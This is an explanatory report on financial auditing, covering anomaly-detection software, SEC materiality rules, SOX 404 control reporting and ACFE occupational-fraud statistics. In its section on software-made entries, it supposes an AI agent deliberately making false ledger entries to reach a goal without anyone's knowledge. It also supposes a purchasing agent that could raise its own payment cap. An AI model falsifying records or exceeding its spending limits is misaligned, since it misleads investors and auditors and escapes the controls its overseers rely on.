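On the largest ledger, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single type, entries in an account the company had never used before. An auditor working through the list would have learned very little about the other four types. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies but covered more of the types.

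The researchers also used a public, artificial ledger of 102,429 entries with eight types of anomaly. The detector that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries did not reach one of the types until entry 4,641. Two less precise detectors found all eight types within 1,386 entries. Anomalies that depend on the relationship between several entries almost never appeared in the first 1,000 entries of any detector that worked without labelled examples. A split purchase is an anomaly of this kind, so the simple supplier totals described earlier may well catch it more reliably than a detector that scores each entry separately.

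Reviewers' feedback helped one detector find more anomalies, but mostly of the types it was already finding. When the researchers gave it the correct label for each entry it had ranked highly, the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, while the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

The anomalies in both studies were artificial, so results on real ledgers might be better or worse. They were also common, making up about 1.5% of the entries in the main tests on company ledgers, or 150 times the rate in the false-alarm example. The warning about blind spots probably still applies, because a real auditor rarely has a complete list of the errors the software missed.

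In *PCAOB's Logothetis*, Hood (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job. Part of the remaining work is checking payments the software doesn't flag. An auditor or a company with time for 500 reviews could review the 400 payments the software ranks highest and a random sample of 100 others. The random reviews would find fewer bad payments, but they could reveal a type of error that nobody had trained the software to detect.

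## When a small misstatement still counts

Suppose a reviewer at the example company finds a $2 million error. The company cannot dismiss it just because it is well below the auditor's overall materiality threshold of $5 million. Under US rules, a small misstatement can be material because of what it hides or whom it benefits. A deliberate misstatement can be illegal even if it is immaterial.

### The legal test

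The test for a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about a shareholder vote. TSC's shareholders had voted on exchanging their shares for securities in National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC. One shareholder, Northway, complained that the document sent to voters had left out important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

An appeals court treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, although the fact need not have changed anyone's vote. The court also weighed each omission against what shareholders already knew. The document had disclosed that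 National owned 34% of TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees, so the court would not rule that the chairman's other job was material beyond dispute.

Managers and auditors came to treat errors below 5% as immaterial. In 1999 the SEC's staff objected in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99). The staff accepted 5% as a first step in judging materiality, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

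According to *Earnings Management and the Abuse of Materiality* (Grant, Depree and Grant, 2000), a case against the chemicals company W. R. Grace had drawn attention to the problem. When its medical unit did well, Grace put the profit it did not need into a reserve, which it used to raise profit in weak periods. In 1991 the auditors expected the reserve to reach $23 million by the end of the year and proposed reversing it. Management refused, and the auditors used a generous materiality standard to justify approving the accounts.

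SAB 99 lists nine considerations that can make a small misstatement material. Managers and auditors should ask whether it:

- concerns something the company can measure precisely, such as a bill, or only estimate;
- masks a change in profit or another trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- affects a part of the business that management has presented as important;
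- affects compliance with regulations;
- affects compliance with a loan agreement or another contract;
- raises managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

The list is not exhaustive. If managers or auditors expect a known error to move the share price significantly, they should take that into account. They also cannot dismiss a material error because another error offsets it. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct.

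### A missed bank covenant

A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement. Suppose the example company has borrowed $400 million at 5% interest, and its bank requires profit before interest and tax to be at least six times the interest bill. The bookkeepers then overlook $2 million of December repair bills.

| | As reported | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit | $100 million | $98 million |
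| Interest | $20 million | $20 million |
| Profit before interest and tax | $120 million | $118 million |
| Multiple of interest | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Covenant | Met | Missed |

Although the error is only 2% of reported profit, missing the covenant might allow the bank to demand its $400 million back early, which few investors would consider trivial. The bank might waive the condition, but investors would probably still want to know that the company had needed a waiver. If the covenant required profit of only three times interest, the company would still comfortably meet it after correcting the same error, and the error would probably be immaterial unless another item on the list applied.

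### Deliberate errors below the threshold

The second part of SAB 99 deals with managers who misstate the accounts on purpose but keep each error small. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, had asked why such companies "work so hard to create these errors" if the errors are too small to matter. The SEC staff reason similarly that managers who take the trouble to adjust profit presumably believe investors will care about the result. Their intention is therefore evidence that the amount matters, although it does not make the amount material by itself.

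A company may have broken the law even if the misstatement is immaterial, because Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning enough to satisfy prudent officials. The SEC staff suggest considering how significant the misstatement is, how it arose, what correcting it would cost, and how clear the accounting rule is.

At the example company, a clerk might miss a $300,000 supplier invoice. SAB 99 does not require companies to correct every such error, even after the auditor has pointed it out, although a company that could fix it cheaply would have little excuse for not doing so. If the finance director postponed the same invoice to reach a profit target, the effect on profit would be the same, but SAB 99 says this is unlikely ever to be reasonable.

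The penalties also depend on intent. Congress reserved criminal liability for people who knowingly falsify records or circumvent the controls, and did not want to punish minor or inadvertent failures. Courts have generally held that shareholders cannot sue under these record-keeping provisions, so enforcement falls mainly to the government.

### What the auditor has to report

Under section 10A of the same Act, an auditor who comes across a possible illegal act must work out whether one is likely to have occurred and consider its effect on the accounts, including any fines or damages. The auditor must then tell the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee knows. These duties apply whether or not the act is material, but the auditor need not report one that is "clearly inconsequential".

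Materiality matters again when the auditor decides whether to report an illegal act to the full board. The auditor must do so if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and directors have not dealt with it properly, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

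Under the auditing standards that SAB 99 cites, auditors must report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee whatever its size, but they must report fraud by junior staff directly only if it causes a material misstatement. The distinction makes sense because a senior manager can get around many checks at once. An auditor who discovers intentional misstatements may have to reassess the risk of the whole audit, change the planned tests and consider resigning.

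The false $40,000 consulting invoice leaves profit correct, but whoever submitted it knowingly falsified the company's books, so the auditor would have to report it under section 10A unless it was clearly inconsequential. The statute gives no dollar figure for that exception. A single false $60 taxi claim might qualify, but an invented supplier probably would not. If the finance director had submitted the invoice, the auditor would have to report it directly to the audit committee.

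### Small errors that build up

An error that is immaterial each year can accumulate into a material one. SAB 108, a 2006 bulletin in the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, describes two methods of measuring such errors. The rollover method counts only the error that arose in the current year's profit. The iron curtain method counts the whole error in the year-end balance sheet, regardless of when it arose.

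Suppose $1.5 million of stock disappears from the example company's warehouses each year and nobody writes it off. Profit is $1.5 million too high every year, and the balance sheet includes a growing amount of stock that does not exist.

| Year | Error under the rollover method | Error under the iron curtain method | Part of the total that arose in earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
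| 2 | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 4 | $1.5 million | $6.0 million | $4.5 million |
| 5 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $6.0 million |

A company using only the rollover method would never reach the $5 million threshold. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had let errors grow in this way until correcting them would have materially misstated the current year's profit. Some had concluded that the false asset should stay on the balance sheet forever.

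The iron curtain method has the opposite weakness. If the company wrote off all $7.5 million in year 5, the closing balance sheet would be right and the method would show no error. But that year's profit would be $6 million too low, because it would include losses from the four earlier years.

SAB 108 therefore requires companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either shows a material error. If $5 million were the only test, the example company would have to act in year 4. It could then write off the full $6 million at once, since only $4.5 million of that belongs to earlier years. If it waited until year 5, the earlier losses would total $6 million, too much to charge to a single year, so the company would have to revise its past figures, although none of them was wrong by more than $1.5 million.

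The two methods help only when the error stays on the balance sheet. If a thief took $1.5 million a year through false consulting invoices, which leave profit correct, both methods would still show zero error after five years, even though the company had lost $7.5 million.

### How companies and courts apply the rules

SAB 99 was meant to stop managers dismissing small errors too easily, but managers also use its reasoning to dismiss large ones. Acito and colleagues analysed companies' explanations to the SEC in 108 cases from 2009 to 2015. In half of the explanations that compared the error with earnings, the company admitted that the error had changed earnings by at least 23.7% in some period. In three-quarters of them, the admitted change was at least 7.9%.

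Most companies discussed the bulletin's factors, and about 52% mentioned all nine. About 40% conceded that at least one factor suggested the error was material but still called it immaterial. The SEC challenged only about 16% of the explanations.

Some of these large percentages are misleading, because any error looks large next to a tiny profit. In about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5%, the company had roughly broken even or earned unusually little. But between 17% and 26% of managers' claims that a figure was abnormally low looked doubtful when the researchers compared the figure with other periods, and the SEC challenged none of them. The SEC asked companies to explain only 4.2% of the immaterial errors they corrected, mainly large or complicated ones.

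The SEC's staff have since objected to some of these arguments. In the statement *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned that the bigger an error is, the harder it becomes for other considerations to make it immaterial. Munter added that companies should not simply reverse the factors on SAB 99's list to argue that a large error is immaterial, and noted that managers may want to avoid a full restatement because it can cost them pay they have already received.

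In a full restatement, or "Big R", a company corrects accounts that were materially wrong and warns investors not to rely on them. In a "little r" restatement, it revises the old figures in its next set of accounts, with much less publicity. Little r restatements rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The total number of restatements has also been falling, and *Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026) reports another drop in 2025. Better controls may explain much of both trends, but the same pattern would appear if companies judged their own errors too generously.

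Courts have found SAB 99 persuasive, although it does not bind them. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), a federal appeals court in New York revived a lawsuit that a judge had dismissed because the disputed fees were only 1.7% of the company's revenue. The same court upheld the dismissal of *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* in 2009. The disputed classification in that case affected about 0.3% of the bank's total assets, below the 5% that the court called a good starting point, and the court found no other reason to consider it material.

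Soon after SAB 99 appeared, critics complained that it had replaced a workable rule with an ambiguous one and exposed companies to liability for honest mistakes of judgement. More than two decades later, the law firm Akin Gump's *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022) found that attention from the SEC and the courts had not necessarily brought the clarity that companies and investors wanted.

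The complaint about ambiguity is fair, because two careful auditors could disagree about whether the covenant error would be material if the bank had already promised a waiver. The fear of punishment for honest mistakes seems overstated, since the SEC rarely challenged companies' explanations and SAB 99 allows considerable latitude for clerical errors. A fixed 5% limit would also have a serious drawback, because managers at the example company could overstate profit by $4.9 million every year without consequence.

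The SEC may be changing its approach. It has a new team of lawyers and accountants whose job is to spot when aggressive accounting becomes misleading (Chambers, *SEC has a new accounting enforcement unit. What should you do?*, 2026). But the SEC also uses materiality to reduce what companies must publish. In March 2026 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, stressed that companies need to give only "material" details of their income taxes, even when amounts exceed the thresholds in a new disclosure rule (Bloomberg Tax, *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures*, 2026).

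### Finding the item comes first

These rules have little effect until somebody finds the misstatement. Section 10A would require an auditor who found the false $40,000 invoice to report it, but a sample of 111 items has less than a 1% chance of including it. SAB 99 did not lower the size of error that auditors must look for.

The rules help a little with planning. An auditor who knows that the example company is close to breaching a covenant can look for smaller errors in the figures that affect the covenant. Auditors must also consider warning signs of fraud, such as managers' interest in keeping the share price up, and may find small misstatements as a result. But such signs point towards manipulated profits, and are much less likely to lead an auditor to an employee, or a piece of software, that spends modest sums on the wrong things.

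### When software made the entry

SAB 99 treats small errors leniently if they arise from "the operation of systems or recurring processes in the normal course of business". In 1999 the SEC staff gave a clerical error and a missed invoice as examples. Expenses recorded incorrectly by an AI agent could fit the same description, even if the agent made the same mistake thousands of times.

This leniency covers only insignificant misstatements, and thousands of small ones might be significant together. Munter also rejected the argument that unintentional errors are less likely to be material. If an AI agent overlooked the $2 million of repair bills, the company would still have missed its covenant, and investors would have the same reason to care.

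Intent matters more when the question is whether somebody broke the law. The ban on knowingly falsifying records applies to persons, so an investigator would probably have to ask what the people around the system knew. Suppose an agent wrongly records 1,000 subscriptions of $300 each as equipment, which moves most of the $300,000 cost into later years. This starts as a system error. If the finance director learns of it and leaves it in place to help meet a profit target, it becomes the kind of deliberate misstatement that SAB 99 condemns. Leaving a software error in place is also harder to defend because correcting it at the source often costs little.

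The harder case is an agent that makes false entries to reach a goal, when no person asked for them or knew about them. Treating these entries as routine system errors would be a mistake, because the agent could choose them as selectively as a dishonest manager would, and small individual amounts would be a poor guide to the total. But a test based on management's intent would not cover them, because no manager intended them.

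The SEC has not yet settled this question. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, Hohl said in December 2025 that the staff were considering where existing standards might need to change because of AI and other new technology, but did not discuss intent. EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026) reports that SEC staff want people with the right expertise to oversee companies' use of AI, and want auditors to consider that use when they assess risk. Until there is clearer guidance, an auditor who finds a false entry made by an agent would be wise to investigate it as a possible fraud, and to check the agent's other entries before deciding that the amount is too small to matter.

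## Control weaknesses that are reported, and those that are not

An auditor who finds a false entry, whether a person or an AI agent made it, also has to ask why the company's controls didn't stop it. In the United States, the answer can become public. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, and Section 404 of the act requires public companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. However, investors hear only about the most serious flaws, and often only after the accounts have turned out to be wrong.

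### Who has to report on the controls

Under section 404(a), management assesses the controls as they stand at the end of the financial year and publishes its conclusion. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor gives a separate opinion. Almost every public company has to meet the first requirement, but many are exempt from the second. The exemption depends mainly on public float, which is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Skadden's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework* (2026) sets out the current thresholds:

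| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's opinion on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | Any | Not required |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | Less than $100 million | Not required |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | $100 million or more | Required |
| $700 million or more | Any | Required |

Companies that have recently gone public can also be exempt for up to five years if they stay below certain size limits.

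If outside investors held $1.5 billion of the example company's shares, it would currently need the auditor's opinion. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal published in May, would exempt every company with a public float below $2 billion and every company in its first five years of public reporting. It would exempt about 1,600 more companies, roughly 60% of those that now need the opinion. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

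The main argument for the change is cost. The GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 when companies lost their exemption. Larger companies probably pay more, but for the example company $219,000 would be only 0.2% of pre-tax profit. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies obtain the opinion voluntarily, so most evidently think it is not worth the price.

The evidence on what the opinion achieves is mixed. SEC staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' tests had generally exposed flaws that managers had not disclosed. A more recent study, which the SEC cites in its proposal, found that companies that became exempt in 2020 showed no significant decline in the quality of their accounts or in the weaknesses they disclosed. Those companies all had revenue below $100 million, so the result may not apply to a company ten times that size.

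Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81% of domestic companies would by default go without the opinion, and doubts that Congress gave the SEC the authority to go that far. Managers would still have to assess their own controls.

### Grading a flaw

A control deficiency is a flaw in the design or operation of a control that keeps staff from preventing or catching misstatements in good time. It is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught. A significant deficiency is less severe but still serious enough to report to those who oversee the accounts. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

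The type of flaw does not settle the grade. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses* includes poor documentation and badly designed controls over an important account, and either could fall into any of the three grades. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor has to consider:

1. **Likelihood.** Is there a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement? The answer depends on matters such as how easily someone could steal the asset. The auditor does not have to give a percentage.
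2. **Possible size.** How much money passes through the faulty control, and how much will do so in future?
3. **Compensating controls.** Would another control catch the problem? It counts only if it is precise enough to stop or detect a material misstatement.
4. **Combinations.** Do other flaws affect the same account? Several modest ones can add up to a material weakness.

The auditor also applies the "prudent officials" test from section 13(b) and treats some discoveries as signs of a material weakness. These include fraud of any size by senior management and a material misstatement that the auditor found but the company's controls would have missed.

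The grade depends on what could have gone wrong, even if nothing has yet. Suppose a clerk at the example company steals $4,000 through an invented supplier. The sum is trivial, but investigators find that the clerk could add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment alone, with no upper limit. The clerk could have paid out $6 million and recorded it as equipment. Unless another control would have caught that, the theft has revealed a material weakness.

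Conversely, a large pool of payments that hardly anyone checks may contain no material weakness. The example company has $18 million of such payments, each under $500, and 28% of that money would have to be wrong in the same direction to produce a $5 million misstatement. Unconnected mistakes by hundreds of employees are very unlikely to do that. The argument is much weaker if one piece of software makes the payments.

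### A purchasing agent that can pay new suppliers

Suppose the example company discovers in September that its AI purchasing agent can add a new supplier and pay it up to $500 at a time without anyone checking that the supplier exists. So far the agent has misdirected $900.

The likelihood is easy to judge, because nobody checks these suppliers and software can repeat a fault indefinitely. The possible size depends on the number of payments. Reaching $5 million would take 10,000 payments of $500, or 40 every working day for a year. The company already makes about 480 small payments a day, so these would add only 8%.

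The flaw affects the accounts as well as purchasing, because the agent also chooses how to record what it buys. If it recorded false purchases as expenses, profit would still be correct, but if it recorded them as services paid for in advance, the company would report up to $5 million of assets that it did not have. The PCAOB also tells auditors to identify the controls over unauthorised use of a company's assets where such use could cause a material misstatement. The flaw is therefore probably a material weakness unless another control compensates for it.

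| Other control in place | Most the agent could pay new suppliers in a year | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fixed limit | Material weakness |
| Cap of $500,000 a month on all payments to new suppliers | $6 million | Material weakness |
| Cap of $25,000 a month on all payments to new suppliers | $300,000 | Significant deficiency or lower |

The larger cap does not help, because any cap above about $417,000 a month allows errors of more than $5 million a year. The smaller cap limits the possible error to $300,000, which is 6% of overall materiality. Careful auditors could disagree about whether the remaining flaw is a significant deficiency, but the audit committee would probably want to know about it, since $300,000 is above the company's clearly trivial threshold of $250,000.

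The cap does not compensate for the flaw if the agent can raise it, or if 20 agents each have a separate $25,000 cap and can together spend $6 million a year.

A check after payment could compensate too. Suppose staff review a random 5% of small payments each month. An agent making 40 false payments a day would make about 830 a month, and the sample would include about 42 of them, so a reviewer who looked up the suppliers would discover the problem almost immediately. A faster agent might make all 10,000 payments before the first review. The company would lose $5 million, but it would know in time to correct its accounts, and the auditor could reasonably conclude that there was no material weakness. The auditor grades a weakness by the risk that the accounts will mislead readers, so a company that wants to protect the money itself needs the cap.

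### Who hears about it

The annual report includes any material weakness that exists at the year-end. The auditor must report significant deficiencies in writing to management and the audit committee, but investors normally do not learn of these or of lesser flaws.

Management's year-end report may also omit a material weakness that the company fixed during the year. If the example company adds the $25,000 cap in September, and the cap works long enough to be tested before the year ends in December, the material weakness no longer exists on the assessment date. This gives companies a good reason to fix flaws quickly, but it also means that the published figures understate how often serious flaws occur.

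The auditor does not have to search for anything less severe than a material weakness. With the cap in place, the agent could still misdirect $300,000 a year, and the audit committee might learn of the flaw only if someone found it while looking for something else.

### How many companies report weaknesses

In KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026), 238 of 3,307 annual reports (7%) disclosed at least one material weakness. The share was 4% in the firm's 2021 study and 9% in its 2024 study. Small companies report weaknesses far more often than large ones, as figures from the SEC and from Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a twenty-year review by a software company, show:

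| Type of company | Share reporting ineffective controls, recent average (SEC) | Share in fiscal 2025 (Ideagen) |
|---|---|---|
| Public float of $700 million or more | About 5% | 3.8% |
| Mid-sized, auditor's opinion generally required | About 16% | Not given |
| Smaller, exempt from the auditor's opinion | About 42% | 37.3% |

The SEC's averages, weighted by the number of companies in each group, imply that about a quarter of all public companies report ineffective controls. KPMG's 7% is much lower, presumably because the SEC counted nearly 6,000 companies and KPMG's 3,307 reports leave out many of the smallest.

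Companies do not always fix the weaknesses they report. About a quarter of the smaller, exempt companies reported ineffective controls in four consecutive years, compared with 0.4% of the largest. Ideagen found that 76% of the adverse reports by management in 2025 came from companies that had reported a weakness before. Of these reports, 83.6% cited too few accounting staff or poor training, which a small company may not be able to afford to fix.

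Among companies with material weaknesses, the share citing software, security or access rose from 31% in 2021 to 58% in 2025, according to KPMG, which attributes the rise partly to the growing number of systems that control assessments cover. Many of the failures concerned user access, such as giving people rights they should not have or failing to remove those of former employees. Letting a purchasing agent both add a supplier and pay it is a similar failure.

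### Weaknesses that came out too late

A low rate of reported weaknesses among large companies could mean that their controls are better, or that they find and admit fewer of their weaknesses. To separate the two, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had corrected errors in their published accounts, where the errors could be linked to weak controls. All of these companies had weaknesses when they published the wrong figures. Rice and Weber checked what each had reported about its controls at the time.

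Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness. The rest, and their auditors, had mostly reported that the controls were effective. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over the study period, so a decline in reported weaknesses is not good evidence that controls are improving.

Other research finds a similar pattern. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them, or 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. The figure may be lower partly because the sample was broader, since not every restatement results from a weak control. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies that admitted weaknesses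 for 2004 only when they amended their reports. These companies tended to be larger than the 344 that had disclosed weaknesses the first time, and were more likely to have restated their accounts. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* reports that some companies never disclose the weakness, even after a restatement.

Managers and auditors can reasonably say in their defence that weaknesses are hard to see before an error appears. They have to judge what a control might miss in future, whereas a researcher who already knows about the error can work backwards to its cause. Tests of controls also use small samples, and a sample of 22 items will usually miss a failure that occurs 2% of the time.

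The defence explains some of the unreported weaknesses, but probably not all of them. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose existing weaknesses if they needed outside funding or paid their auditor more for other services. Both give someone a reason not to report a weakness without making it harder to find. Companies were more likely to disclose when the auditor had put in more effort or when the management or auditor had recently changed, which suggests that more work or a fresh look would have revealed some of the unreported weaknesses.

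The 32.4% figure covers only companies whose weaknesses led to errors that they later had to correct. It leaves out companies that found a weakness early and fixed it, those whose weaknesses never caused an error, and those whose errors nobody has found. It is therefore not an estimate of the share of all material weaknesses that companies report.

Enforcement may further discourage managers from disclosing control weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the 2015 study, restating companies were more likely to face penalties if they had previously disclosed weaknesses. This held even among cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. One explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot later say they were unaware of it, while those who reported effective controls can argue that such judgements are difficult. Regulators could reduce the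 incentive not to disclose by asking, after every restatement, what management knew when it approved the controls.

### Britain's new declaration

The UK is introducing a different system. The revised Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards to describe how they monitored and reviewed their company's risk management and controls, and to declare whether its "material controls" worked effectively at the year-end. The first mandatory declarations will appear from mid-February 2027, according to EY's *Provision 29* (2026), so there is not yet a British failure rate to compare with the American ones.

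The British declaration is broader than an American one because it also covers controls over operations and compliance with the law. But each board decides which controls are material, and the Code does not require an auditor's opinion on the result. A board that chooses a short list has fewer possible failures to declare. The audit committee of British Land, a property company, had this problem in mind when it warned against too narrow a set of controls. Most boards would probably not list a $500 limit on a purchasing agent, although they might list the process for approving new suppliers.

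EY reviewed how more than 100 large listed companies described their preparations in annual reports for 2025. About 90% gave at least some detail of the steps they had taken, but only 41% mentioned testing their material controls. About a quarter explained well where the board's confidence in those controls would come from. Boards usually start with a signed statement from the manager who runs the control, and specialist teams and internal auditors carry out further checks.

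None of these companies mentioned using an outside firm to test its material controls, and the mining company Rio Tinto said it had sought no external assurance over them. Companies may still add outside checks before publishing their first declarations. If they do not, the early results will be hard to interpret, because American companies often reported effective controls shortly before restating their accounts, even when an auditor had given a separate opinion.

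## How internal theft is found, and how long it lasts

Companies lose money to their own staff even when boards and auditors have called the controls effective. Some of the most detailed evidence on how companies discover these losses comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud, or fraud by people against the organisations they work for. Examiners in 143 countries and territories investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025 and described them in a survey.

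The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The middle half of losses fell between $22,000 and $600,000. The mean loss, $1,457,000, is 14 times the median because a fifth of the cases cost at least $1 million, so the median is a better guide to a typical fraud. About 6% of the cases involved falsified financial statements. For these, ACFE counted the size of the misstatement as the loss, although that money may never have left the organisation.

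### Losses by type of theft

The false consulting invoice described earlier is a billing scheme, in which an employee gets the organisation to pay a false invoice or pay for personal purchases. In a payroll scheme, the organisation pays invented employees or pays for hours nobody worked. In an expense scheme, an employee makes false or inflated claims for reimbursement.

| Type of fraud | Middle half of losses | Median loss | Median duration | Typical loss per month |
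|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | $20,000 to $371,000 | $90,000 | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Payroll | $18,000 to $230,000 | $63,000 | 13 months | $4,800 |
| Expense claims | $10,000 to $100,000 | $35,000 | 18 months | $1,900 |
| All cases | $22,000 to $600,000 | $104,000 | 12 months | $9,400 |

At the example company, stealing $1,900 a month would take about four expense claims just under the $500 approval limit. Expense schemes last longer than any other type of theft in the study, probably because few people look closely at small claims.

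ACFE interprets the $9,400 as the cost of each further month a fraud goes undetected. This is a rough average, but the study's other figures are consistent with it. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years. For frauds lasting between seven months and four years, the median loss works out at roughly $8,000 to $11,000 a month, however long they ran. Time to detection therefore seems to explain much of the difference in losses.

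The cost and duration of a fraud also vary with the perpetrator's rank. Frauds by staff-level employees cost a median of $50,000 and lasted 8 months. Those by owners and executives cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months, so they cost more than three times as much per month.

### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

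| Method of detection | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months | $133,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months | $135,000 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months | $138,000 |
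| External audit | 2% | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months | $66,000 |
| Notification by police or other law enforcement | 2% | 24 months | $500,000 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months | $125,000 |

Other methods account for the remaining 5%. The losses in the last column come from a table covering only 1,044 cases, and one of ACFE's charts gives somewhat different medians, so small differences in loss between methods mean little.

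External auditors found only 2% of the frauds, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited. The frauds they found were large and long-running, as one would expect when auditors examine accounts once a year and look for material misstatements.

ACFE concludes that organisations that actively look for fraud find it up to four times faster and lose less. The "four times" figure compares the extremes, 24 months for frauds that the police reported and 6 months for those that surveillance detected. Reconciliation and automated monitoring found frauds sooner than tips did, but the median losses were no lower, possibly because these methods tend to catch thieves who take money quickly. Frauds that reconciliation exposed cost about $20,000 a month, compared with $11,500 for those that tips exposed.

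The 3% for automated monitoring looks low given how many organisations analyse their data. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organisations used some kind of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half used the most common kinds, such as anomaly detection. Software may sometimes be the first to flag cases that examiners credit to internal audit or management review. It may also stop some thefts so early that they never become cases.

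### Small thefts at large companies

Most of these frauds would have been far too small to matter to the example company's external auditor. The study includes 610 cases at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more. The next table compares the losses in those cases with the example company's overall materiality of $5 million.

| Losses at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Amount | Share of overall materiality |
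|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $30,000 | 0.6% |
| Median | $145,000 | 2.9% |
| 75th percentile | $1,000,000 | 20% |

More than half of these losses were below $250,000, the threshold under which the auditor would not list a misstatement, yet someone found every one of them. A theft too small to be likely to appear in an audit sample can still be obvious to a colleague who knows that the consultant on the invoice never did any work.

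Discovery often comes too late to get the money back. Across all the cases, 56% of organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything.

### Cases the study leaves out

The study includes only detected frauds, and only those where the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The 12-month median therefore means that half of these cases, not half of all thefts, were discovered within a year. If organisations eventually caught half of all thefts, and half of those within 12 months, they would discover only a quarter of all thefts in the first year.

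The losses are also unrepresentative of detected frauds. Examiners volunteered their cases, and ACFE asked each for the largest one they had investigated in the period. About 59% had investigated more than five in the previous two years. The largest of *n* randomly drawn cases has an even chance of exceeding a share 0.5^(1/*n*) of all cases, which is 87% for five cases and 97% for 20. The typical detected theft is therefore probably much smaller than $104,000, and many petty thefts never reach a fraud examiner.

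### Whether controls reduce losses

All 18 controls that ACFE studied were associated with lower median losses. Where managers regularly reviewed accounts and transactions, the median fraud cost $84,000 and lasted 10 months, compared with $186,000 and 18 months where they did not. Organisations with surprise audits had half the median loss and duration of those without.

Some of this is probably cause and effect, because a check that finds a fraud sooner gives the thief less time. But organisations with a written code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one, and a document is unlikely to halve losses by itself. The code is more likely a sign of a well-run organisation with many other controls.

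A control can also lower the median loss by finding more small frauds. Suppose two companies each suffer five thefts, of $10,000, $20,000, $90,000, $150,000 and $300,000. The first company finds only the three largest, so its median loss is $150,000. The second has surprise audits and finds all five, so its median loss is $90,000. The audits appear to reduce losses by 40%, although both companies lost $570,000.

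The evidence that fraud training leads to more tips is weaker than it looks. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% worked for organisations that provided training, and ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of all the organisations trained their employees, so trained staff would have sent about two-thirds of the tips even if the training had no effect.

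### Estimates of undetected fraud

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, but a sudden increase in scrutiny can show how many there were. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the increase that accompanied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched them for other scandals.

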